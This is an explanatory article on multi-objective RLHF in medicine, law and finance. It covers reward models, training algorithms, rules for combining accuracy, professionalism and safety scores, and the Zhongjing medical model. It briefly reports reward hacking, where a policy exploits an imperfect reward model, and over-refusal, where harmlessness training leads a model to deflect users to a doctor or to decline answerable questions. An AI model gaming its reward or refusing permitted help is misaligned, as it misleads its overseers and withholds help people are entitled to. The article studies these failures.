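# Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback in specialist domains: combining accuracy, professionalism and safety

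## Why specialist feedback has several criteria, and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on people's judgments of its answers. This requires a single score for each answer, which the model is trained to increase. In a specialist domain, a professional field such as medicine or law, the best judges are practitioners, and they judge an answer by several criteria: whether it is accurate, whether a competent professional would have given it, and whether following it could harm someone. Multi-objective RLHF is a family of methods for training one model on several criteria.

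Suppose a patient with a bad back asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen he can take in a day. One answer gives only the usual limit for over-the-counter use, 1,200 milligrams. The figure is right, but a reader who has a stomach ulcer or takes a blood thinner could bleed after following it. The other answer only tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any painkiller, which is safe but tells him almost nothing. Two doctors who agree on every medical fact may disagree about which answer is better, because they differ on how much risk a useful figure is worth. A verdict of "better" doesn't record that reason. An answer with both the figure and the warning would be better than either, but judges can only choose among the answers the model has produced.

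### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first need a model that can already respond to questions. They then collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is usually the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the model being trained, called the policy, so that its answers receive high scores.

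The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links the comparisons to the scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the ibuprofen answer with the figure a score of 2 and the cautious one a score of 1. From this gap of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a doctor picks the answer with the figure. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make doctors' actual choices more probable, using the negative logarithm of each choice's probability as the penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if a doctor picks the answer with the figure and 1.31 if she picks the cautious one, so picking the cautious answer pulls the scores together much more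 strongly than picking the other pushes them apart. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

When score gaps are inferred from doctors' choices, the reasons for those choices are lost, which is a problem when there are several criteria. If 73 out of 100 doctors choose the bare figure, the best-fitting gap is about one point, whether the other 27 were careless or all thought the bare figure dangerous. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns some average trade-off between usefulness and risk, but nobody chose that trade-off, and it is hard to determine from the trained model.

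For the reinforcement learning step, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the policy's answer and $R$ is the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice, the penalty subtracted from each answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its starting probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that is now 150 times as likely as at the start loses about half a point.

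The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the doctors' judgment. Without it, the policy will eventually drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. Many developers, Lambert notes, have dropped the penalty when they train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but most advice to patients can't be checked in that way.

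Three algorithms recur in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main algorithm in early RLHF, makes answers more likely when they score better than expected, and it limits how much one update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, predicts the expected score. It is about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of compute. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

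Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, and Shen and colleagues leave it outside their framework. But the derivation Lambert presents shows that it solves the same problem, maximizing reward while staying close to the starting model, with the reward implicit in the policy's own probabilities. According to Lambert, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but developers use it widely because it is simple.

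The choice of algorithm affects how several criteria can be combined. DPO in its basic form learns only from which of two answers was preferred, so any weighing of accuracy against safety must be done before training begins. PPO and GRPO can use any numerical score for an answer, however it was produced.

### Rubrics and AI graders

That number can come from a rubric instead of comparisons. A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with points or weights. Lambert reproduces instructions for a language model to write rubrics for science questions. Each rubric has 7 to 20 items. Essential, important and optional items carry weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might give five points for the correct daily limit, five for a warning about ulcers and blood thinners, and two for plain wording. Whoever writes this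 rubric has to decide that the warning is worth as much as the limit, which a doctor choosing between two answers never has to do.

A grader must then decide whether an answer meets each item. The grader can be a person, but in training it is usually another language model, because reinforcement learning produces far more answers than a panel of doctors could read. AI graders can also replace people in the comparisons. By Lambert's figures, a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per question, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. The gap is presumably wider when the human judges are physicians.

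His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. For example, language models tend to favour their own answers over those of other models. Bias is a bigger concern for training than noise, because random errors partly cancel out over many answers, while a policy can learn to exploit anything its grader consistently overrates.

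### Accuracy, professionalism and safety

*Zhongjing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a report on a Chinese medical language model of the same name, gives usable definitions for medicine in its instructions to the doctors who ranked the model's answers. Accuracy means correct scientific knowledge, especially in diagnosis and medication, and admitting when the model doesn't know. Safety means protecting the patient and refusing to give information that may cause harm. Professionalism means understanding what the patient is asking, explaining medical matters clearly, and asking about the patient's condition when the answer depends on it. A warm manner comes under a separate heading, fluency.

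In law, accuracy means citing cases that exist and statutes that are in force in the right jurisdiction. A professional answer sets out its reasoning so that another lawyer can check it, and points out which missing facts would change the conclusion. Safety means protecting the client from harm, such as missing a filing deadline or disclosing something the other side can use. In financial advice, accuracy means correct figures and tax rules, professionalism means a recommendation that fits the client's debts and time horizon, and safety means not pushing the client towards losses they could not bear.

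An answer can be accurate but unprofessional. *PRBench* (2025), a test of language models in law and finance with more than 1,100 tasks and 19,000 expert-written rubric criteria, found that models frequently reached their conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A lawyer could not rely on such an answer even if its conclusion were right.

Accuracy and safety are much harder to separate. A wrong dose is both inaccurate and unsafe, and a wrong filing deadline is the legal equivalent. Yang and colleagues list accuracy under safety. If a developer scores accuracy and safety separately and adds the results, a wrong dose lowers the total twice and a muddled explanation lowers it only once, whether or not anyone intended that weighting. The overlap also means the two criteria conflict less often, since both count against a wrong dose. They do conflict in cases like the ibuprofen question,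 where a true statement is dangerous for some readers, or where the safest reply is to say very little.

### Four places to combine the criteria

Training one model on several criteria requires combining them at some stage. Experts can weigh the criteria themselves and give one overall judgment, or developers can combine them in the reward model, in the training update, or afterwards by merging trained models. Systems for medicine, law and therapy differ mainly in which of these methods they use.

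The oldest and simplest way to combine the criteria is to leave it to the expert. The doctors who worked on Zhongjing applied a written order of priorities themselves and gave a single ranking of the answers. Training then followed the standard procedure with PPO. The drawback is that the ranking doesn't preserve the separate judgments, so if the developers later decide that safety should have counted for more, they have to go back to the doctors.

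According to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), the typical alternative is to have judges pick a winner on each criterion separately, train one reward model per criterion, and add the scores with fixed weights. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, did something similar, using an AI grader, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare answers on a dozen principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. He points out that the weighted sum gains nothing in theory, because a weighted sum of rewards is a single reward.

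Williams found that separate criteria improved measurement. Narrow questions are easier to judge, and a combination of twelve small reward models built on GPT-2-medium predicted human preferences slightly better than a single reward model with about twenty times as many parameters. Separate scores also let Williams see what people had been rewarding. When he fitted the weights to human choices, the principle against sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, got a negative weight because the people in the data had tended to pick the more flattering answer. A single reward model would have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, whereas with separate scores a developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new feedback. Williams worked with small models and everyday chat, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine or law.

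Combining the scores in the training update keeps them separate for longer. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, calculate how far an answer beat expectations on each objective (a criterion used to train the model), then weight these differences and add them. Waiting to combine the scores makes little difference with a plain sum, but it matters when training rescales each criterion first. If accuracy runs from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, accuracy dominates the sum of the raw scores, while dividing each score by its own spread gives the two comparable influence.

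Lee and colleagues also make the weights adjustable. The prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and a single policy learns to follow whatever mixture it is given. Training shifts towards the mixtures the policy currently handles worst, in order to cover the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where improving one objective means worsening another. In tests on general chat and summarization, this matched or beat methods that keep several models. It took about nine hours of computing on one graphics processor, a tenth of what would be needed for a separate model for each mixture. It is less clear whether a medical system should let patients set the weights, because unsafe advice could still harm a patient who had turned harmlessness down to 20%.

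Merging combines the objectives after training. In the simplest version, developers train one model per objective and average the models' parameters in the proportions they want. A variant keeps the models separate and mixes their next-word probabilities while generating an answer, which requires running all of them at every step.

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to specialist models. Its method, MergeAlign, starts from a base model with parameters $\theta$, a medical or financial version $\theta_d$, and a general assistant with safety training $\theta_a$, and adds both sets of changes to the base:

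$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + (\theta_d - \theta) + (\theta_a - \theta)$$

With 8 billion parameters, the merged models matched the general assistant on safety tests and lost little performance on medical and financial ones. Further training on preference pairs with ORPO, a method related to DPO, made the medical model about 15% safer but did not make the financial one safer, with some loss of specialist performance. The comparison somewhat favors merging, because the extra training used a technique that changes few parameters. The safety tests consisted of general prompts that invite harmful replies, so a merged model could pass all of them and still recommend the 1,200 milligrams to the patient with an ulcer.

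## Four rules for turning several scores into one, on a single example

Developers who combine accuracy, professionalism and safety need a rule for turning several scores into one, and the choice of rule can change which answer ranks first. In this invented example, a model has produced four answers to the ibuprofen question, and doctors have scored each from 0 to 1 on the three criteria. Answer A states the limit correctly and explains it well, but has no warning about ulcers or blood thinners. Answer B is passable in every respect. Answer C mostly sends the patient to a pharmacist. Answer D has the right limit and most of the warnings, but is muddled.

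| Answer | Accuracy | Professionalism | Safety | Mean of all three | Mean without safety | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.767 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.683 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

### Four rules, four winners

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, A wins because its high accuracy and professionalism scores make up for its low safety score. This is called compensation, and it is the main objection to weighted sums in specialist work. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some requirements, such as safety, legality and privacy, should be non-negotiable, and that a weighted sum allows a gain in helpfulness to offset violations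 of them.

Changing the weights helps, but someone has to know what they should be. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives mining as a case where weighted sums work well, because each mineral's market price can serve as its weight. A warning about bleeding has no market price to use. Small changes in the weights can also change the result. If accuracy and professionalism share the remaining weight equally, A wins when safety's weight is below 36%, D wins between 36% and 50%, and C wins above 50%. Equal weights put safety at 33%, so a developer who raised it to 37% would get D instead of A.

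A priority order, or lexicographic order, ranks the criteria and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. With safety first, C wins, and it would still beat an answer with 0.94 for safety and perfect scores elsewhere. Exact ties are rare when scores have decimals, so the top criterion nearly always decides the winner. Coarser grades produce more ties, so the lower criteria matter more often. If doctors only marked answers as safe or unsafe, and counted anything from 0.7 up as safe, then B, C and D would tie on safety and D would win on accuracy.

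Training a model on a strict order is also difficult. *SPA* (2025) considers language models that put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, and concludes that fully optimizing harmlessness before helpfulness is infeasible. Its method approximates the order by building preference pairs that follow it and training on them with DPO or a similar algorithm.

A safety limit excludes answers below a minimum safety score, then selects the one that does best on the other criteria. With a limit of 0.6, A is excluded, and D has the highest mean on accuracy and professionalism among the remaining answers. D wins with any limit above 0.40 and up to 0.75. If the limit were 0.8, only C would pass, and the patient would be sent to the pharmacist. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, recommends hard limits for safety but notes that they can cause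 over-refusal, where a model declines requests it could have answered safely. In training, developers often enforce the limit with a penalty that adjusts to how far the model is breaking it.

The last rule, the minimum, judges an answer by its lowest score. B wins because its lowest score, 0.70, is higher than D's score for professionalism. The minimum allows no compensation, but it also gives no credit for improving any criterion except the weakest. An answer with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 would only tie with B, although it is clearly better. The usual fix is to add a very small multiple of the ordinary sum, which breaks such ties.

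The rules also differ in how much they depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the doctors graded safety more harshly, so that each safety score was squared: 0.16 for A, 0.49 for B, 0.90 for C and 0.56 for D. The four answers are still in the same order on safety. C still wins under the priority order, and D still wins under the limit if the developers square the limit too. But D now also wins with equal weights, by less than 0.001, and it wins under the minimum because B's lowest score has fallen to 0.49. The weighted sum and the minimum only make sense if 0.7 for safety is comparable to 0.7 for accuracy.

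Reward models make this worse for the minimum. Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so a safety reward model could add 100 points to every answer's score and stay just as accurate. Safety would then never be the lowest score.

### Why no weights make B the winner

B is the winner under the minimum, but no weighted sum can select it. Let $w_s$ be the weight on safety. A has 0.95 on both other criteria, so its total is

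$$0.95(1-w_s) + 0.40\,w_s = 0.95 - 0.55\,w_s$$

no matter how accuracy and professionalism divide the rest. B's total is always 0.70. So B beats A only if $w_s$ is above 0.4545. C's total is lowest when professionalism, its weakest criterion, takes all the remaining weight, and even then it is $0.50 + 0.45\,w_s$. So B beats C only if $w_s$ is below 0.4444. No weight satisfies both conditions.

This is odd, because no single answer is better than B on everything. A is less safe than B, C is less accurate, and D is less professional. B is therefore on the Pareto front, and so are the other three answers.

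Plotting each answer as a point, with one axis per criterion, shows the reason for the difference. Each set of weights gives a flat plane a different tilt, and the winner is the first point the plane touches as it moves in from the high-scoring side. By changing the tilt, a developer can select any point where the front bulges outwards. B sits in a dent between A and C, so the plane always touches another point first.

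The dent disappears if the model may vary its answer. Suppose it gives A 45% of the time and C the other 55%. Its average scores are then 0.7575 for accuracy, 0.7025 for professionalism and 0.7025 for safety, all higher than B's. This works only if A's share is between 44.4% and 45.5%. Because the mixture is better on every average, its weighted sum is higher than B's under any weights. That sum is an average of A's and C's weighted sums, so at least one of them must be higher than B's, which is why B can't win.

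Language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so their answers vary. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that when policies can be random, the set of average scores they can achieve has no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. If each policy has to give one fixed answer, as in the comparison between A, B, C and D, a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. A related theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers any rule whose combined score rises whenever one average rises and the others stay the same. The best policy under such a rule mixes no more fixed policies than there are objectives, so at most three here.

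If the aim is good averages over many patients, a weighted sum loses nothing in principle, but it can be hard to control which policy training produces. With no weight on accuracy, 55% on professionalism and 45% on safety, A and C tie at 0.7025, and so does every mixture of them. Training could end up anywhere between always giving A and always giving C. Qiu and colleagues prefer a rule called Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value on each criterion and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. Different weights then lead to different mixtures of A and C. The rule also works for fixed answers. The best score on each criterion here is 0.95, so with equal weights the largest shortfalls are 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.40 for D, and B is the best choice under this rule.

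*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss parts of the front in language-model training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best of all possible policies. Training adjusts the parameters of one network in small steps, and the paper points out that the relation between those parameters and the objectives is far from convex. It therefore changes the weights during training. The non-convexity is a good reason to doubt that training with fixed weights will find the best policy, but it doesn't show that a perfect optimizer would fail to find it.

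### Averages and the single patient

The bigger problem with the mixture is that no patient receives the average. A, with its safety score of 0.40, goes to 45% of patients, and the rest get C, which is safe but not much use. The 2014 survey makes this objection about systems that choose drug treatments, using the example of a policy that gives one patient strong symptom relief with severe side effects and the next little relief with few side effects. The averages may look excellent, but each patient would probably be unhappy.

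The disagreement is about when to apply the rule. A developer can average the scores over many answers and then apply the rule to the averages, or apply the rule to each answer and then average the results. The literature calls these scalarized expected returns and expected scalarized returns. Under the minimum they differ a lot:

| | Minimum of the average scores | Average of the minimum scores |
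|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| A 45% of the time, C 55% | 0.7025 | 0.455 |

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends scoring each outcome before averaging when only one outcome matters to the user, such as a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment. Averaging first suits someone who uses the same policy many times, such as a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, so the problem is easy to overlook.

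*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the minimum of the averages. It shows that maximizing this minimum is equivalent to finding the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as small as possible. In the example, those are the weights that produced the tie, and the value is again 0.7025. The minimum of the averages is the wrong objective for the ibuprofen question.

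Scoring each outcome first is awkward in much of reinforcement learning, because rewards arrive step by step and standard methods rely on adding them up. This is mostly not a problem for a single answer to a patient, because the grader scores the complete answer once and a developer can use the minimum of the three scores as the reward. Long conversations are harder. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying the rule to the whole outcome from applying it at every step. Applying it at every step makes sense when a bad combination of scores at one moment is harmful in itself. In a conversation with a patient, for example, a dangerous reply in the third message might cause harm before a correction in the fifth.

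The same issue affects safety limits. If the limit of 0.6 applies only to average safety, giving D every time is no longer the best policy. A policy that gives A to three patients in seven and D to the other four has an average safety of exactly 0.6, and its mean on accuracy and professionalism is 0.84, compared with 0.75 for always giving D. It meets the limit but gives almost half the patients an answer that the limit was supposed to exclude.

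Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. They measure safety as a cost, with anything above zero unsafe. In one example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5, so the average is −2.5 even though the second answer is unsafe. They also started with a model that met the average limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and training it further under that limit did not make it safer. When they instead penalized each unsafe answer and gave no credit for extra safety elsewhere, the number of unsafe answers fell.

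*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends the average limit by arguing that enforcing a limit on every possible answer makes training brittle, because it means optimizing for the worst case over an enormous set of responses. Peng and colleagues' method reduces unsafe answers, but they accept that guaranteeing the safety of every answer may be impossible. Their method still seems the better compromise for medicine, because a very safe answer to one patient does not protect another who gets a dangerous one.

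### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

A weighted sum can be made much less forgiving by transforming the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this in a way that also gives reward-model scores a common meaning. For each criterion they pick a reference answer to the same question, and define an answer as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. With a score $r$ for the answer and $r^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of this as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The training score is the logarithm of that probability:

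$$u = \log \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$$

The logarithm comes from RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good, this multiplies the starting probability by the probability of being good, which is the same as sampling from the starting model and keeping only the good answers.

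For several criteria, the natural goal is an answer that is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}) = \log P(\text{good on every criterion})$$

So the developer still adds scores, but the sum now stands for "accurate and professional and safe".

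Wang and colleagues compare two answers to show the effect. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria. The other has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The balanced answer's raw score gaps are 2.20 and 2.20, and the lopsided answer's are −0.20 and 4.60. Both pairs add up to 4.39, so training on the raw sum would not favor either answer. The balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good on both criteria, compared with 45% for the lopsided one, so the transformed sum favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

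The transformation also reduces the reward for making a good answer slightly better. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such answers, so the raw score would strongly reward the policy for exploiting the reward model's errors.

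Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success if it scored above the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled answers. It kept this advantage even when the model had changed little from its starting point and had few chances to hack the reward, which suggests that requiring both qualities had a benefit beyond reducing reward hacking. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the answers, so the results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

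One result from Wang and colleagues bears directly on answer C. When they trained a model for harmlessness alone on raw scores, it learned to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, because the reward model gave such replies high scores. The transformation made these replies much less common. In a test on helpfulness, neither of its two steps, subtracting the reference score and taking the log-sigmoid, improved the results by itself.

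Developers still have to choose a trade-off with this method. A lower reference for one criterion is easier to beat, so the score on that criterion levels off sooner and training concentrates on the others. Only harmlessness used a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", as its reference. A medical developer might want a stricter reference, since a refusal can also hurt a patient who needs the information.

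Independence is the less plausible assumption in medicine. It means that, for a given answer, knowing whether a judge finds it accurate doesn't help predict whether the same judge finds it safe. But the two judgments overlap, because an error such as a wrong dose can make an answer both inaccurate and unsafe. If the same 60% of doctors would pass an answer on accuracy and on safety, its chance of passing both is 60%, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 36%.

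If the scores in the example are independent probabilities of being good on each criterion, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of the scores, not the minimum. The products are 0.361 for A, 0.343 for B, 0.285 for C and 0.392 for D. D wins, and A still ranks above B despite its poor safety. With multiplication, high scores can still make up for a low one, but less easily than with an average. A soft minimum, which some medical models use in training, is another compromise between the average and the strict minimum.

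### Combining criteria and combining doctors

So far each answer has had one score per criterion, as though the doctors agreed. When they disagree, we also have to combine their judgments, and the result can depend on whether we combine across doctors or across criteria first. Suppose three doctors judge whether an answer is accurate and whether it is safe, and each would accept it only if it is both.

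| | Accurate? | Safe? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Doctor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Taking a majority on each criterion first leads to acceptance, because two of the three doctors find the answer accurate and two find it safe. Taking a majority of the overall verdicts leads to rejection, even though none of the doctors has made a logical error.

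Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a case where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The judges' votes follow the same pattern as the doctors', so the defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability and loses if it counts votes on each of the two issues. List and Pettit call these the conclusion-driven and premise-driven approaches.

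They also proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No method can guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions, counts everyone equally, and treats every question in the same way. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this theorem as the first of a long series of impossibility theorems.

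A group can avoid this conflict by giving up one of the conditions. It can discuss a case until opinions are close enough that the conflict doesn't arise, or give one person the authority to settle it. It can also treat some questions as more basic and let the votes on those determine the rest, which is called the premise-driven approach. A medical developer might hold a meeting of the doctors, give a senior doctor the final say, or take separate votes on accuracy and safety and combine the results by a fixed rule.

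Developers make this choice, knowingly or not, whenever they design a feedback form. Zhongjing's doctors weighed the criteria themselves before giving a ranking, which is close to the conclusion-driven approach. Training a separate reward model for each criterion is close to the premise-driven one. If votes are replaced with numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, whether the order matters depends on the rule. Equal weights give two thirds in either order. The minimum gives two thirds if the developer averages across doctors first, but one third if the developer takes each doctor's minimum first. This is the same effect as with the mixture of A and C, but across doctors instead of patients.

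Voting on each criterion separately preserves the reasons for a verdict and makes use of different expertise, since a pharmacist may be the best judge of a dose and a family doctor of whether the explanation is clear. But separate votes can produce verdicts that nobody supports. List and Pettit's example with three questions applies directly to accuracy, professionalism and safety. If each of three doctors objects to an answer on a different criterion, all three reject it, yet it passes every criterion by two votes to one. A developer may reasonably want one serious safety objection to be enough to reject an answer, and a majority vote on safety would hide that objection.

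Treating the criteria as voters is not a good way to avoid these questions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* rejects the idea in a section that begins ["Objectives are not agents"]. Voting rules are meant to be fair to people, and there is no reason to be fair to a criterion such as accuracy. One criterion may matter far more than another, or matter only once an answer is safe, and a vote among criteria can't express that.

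*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of combination in a system for training simulated robots. One set of weights describes how each teacher trades off the criteria, and another describes how much each teacher counts. If the teachers were doctors, how much safety matters and whose opinion to trust would be separate decisions. A hospital could give its pharmacist more influence over the final score without making dosage the most important criterion.

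## Zhongjing: doctors rank answers by a fixed order of priorities

Zhongjing, a Chinese medical model, is an early example of doctors combining the criteria themselves. A team at Zhengzhou University built the 13-billion-parameter model in 2023. They pre-trained it further on medical text, then fine-tuned it on dialogues, including about 70,000 multi-turn conversations based on real consultations, and finally applied RLHF.

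### Nine abilities, one ranking

The doctors ranked answers using a list of nine abilities under three headings, in descending order of importance. If two abilities conflicted, the doctors went by the higher one.

| Order | Heading | Ability | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Accuracy | Give correct medical knowledge and admit ignorance |
| 2 | Safety | Safety | Protect the patient and refuse harmful information |
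| 3 | Safety | Ethics | Follow medical ethics and respect the patient's choices |
| 4 | Professionalism | Comprehension | Understand what the patient asks and needs |
| 5 | Professionalism | Clarity | Explain medical matters clearly and concisely |
| 6 | Professionalism | Initiative | Ask about the patient's condition when necessary |
| 7 | Fluency | Coherence | Avoid logical errors and irrelevant material |
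| 8 | Fluency | Consistency | Avoid contradictions in style and content |
| 9 | Fluency | Warm tone | Be friendly, and neither cold nor overly brief |

Accuracy is the first of the three abilities under safety, so it ranks above protecting the patient. Of the four invented answers to the ibuprofen question, A (the right limit without a warning) and D (the right limit with most of the warnings, but muddled) tie on accuracy, and D wins on protecting the patient. The result is odd when A is compared only with C, which mostly sends the patient to a pharmacist. A wins on accuracy, so its missing warning is never considered. A doctor who judged the three abilities together might well choose C.

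Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practicing physicians, ranked 20,000 items. Half came from the model's training data and half from outside it, so that the feedback would also cover unfamiliar questions. The annotators judged each turn of a dialogue separately. The model produced four answers per question, and the annotators ranked them independently. When two annotators disagreed, a third medical expert decided.

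A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and Yang and colleagues fitted a single reward model to these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They initialized the model from the medical base model instead of the chat-tuned version because they thought too much conversational training might interfere with scoring. They then ran standard PPO training.

A ranking can't show that all four answers are wrong. The least bad of four wrong doses would still win its three pairs, and the reward model would learn to score it highly. For questions beyond the model's ability, the team therefore rewrote wrong answers by hand as replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't know", which fits the first ability on the list. The policy could overuse this reply and decline questions it could have answered. The published tests measured wins, ties and losses against other models, but not how often Zhongjing declined.

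### How a strict order becomes a soft one

The doctors followed a strict order of priorities, but the reward model received only the winner of each pair. Suppose doctors compare two curt answers to the ibuprofen question, and only one has the warning about ulcers and blood thinners. If 80% of doctors notice the difference and choose the answer with the warning, while the rest choose at random, that answer wins 90% of the time. Now suppose neither answer has the warning, but one is friendly and the other curt. Tone is easy to judge, so the friendly answer wins, say, 95% of the time. The data show only a win in both cases, although safety decided the first comparison and tone, the least important of the nine abilities, decided the second.

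In the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points and a 95% win rate to a gap of 2.9. Both gaps are measured from the same curt answer without a warning, so the friendly answer without the warning scores 0.7 points more than the curt answer with it. The reward model therefore predicts that doctors would prefer the friendly answer 68% of the time, although under the written order they should prefer the curt answer with the warning. The size of a gap reflects how consistently doctors choose, which is not the same as how much the criterion matters.

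If doctors also compared those two answers directly, the 80% who notice the missing warning would choose the curt answer and nearly all the others would choose the friendly one, so the answer with the warning would be chosen 81% of the time. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit puts that answer 1.1 points ahead. Whether the fitted scores follow the doctors' order therefore depends on how often the sampled answers set safety against tone.

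*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this. When judgments depend on something missing from the data, such as which criterion decided each comparison, fitting a Bradley–Terry model implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. In this example, the average is about 86% for the curt answer with the warning, 57% for the friendly one and 8% for the curt one without the warning.

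In *Enhancing the Traditional Chinese Medicine Capabilities of Large Language Model*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) deliberately used Borda count to train a model that writes herbal prescriptions. They ranked the model's candidate answers by word overlap with a reference answer, by similarity of meaning, and by AI graders' scores for completeness, professionalism and fluency. They then added up each answer's positions in these rankings and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Every ranking counts equally and no ranking is devoted to safety, so a prescription with a dangerous dose could still be preferred for its wording and fluency.

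In principle, a single score can encode a strict order of priorities. *SPA* includes a proof for two criteria: with a large enough weight on the higher one, no gain on the lower one can make up for the smallest loss on the higher. If both have whole-number grades from 1 to 10, a weight of 10 is enough. With nine abilities, even if each were only pass or fail, the weights would have to double at every step, and accuracy would count 256 times as much as a warm tone. A reward model won't learn such a ratio from judges who make mistakes. If doctors choose the less accurate answer one time in ten, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is only 2.2 points.

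The order is hard to check as well as to change. A high score from the reward model could mean that an answer is safe or only that it is warm and clear. The third expert's decisions are also ambiguous, because the final ranking doesn't show whether the two doctors disagreed about a medical fact or about whether a small difference in accuracy should count.

### Safer and longer answers

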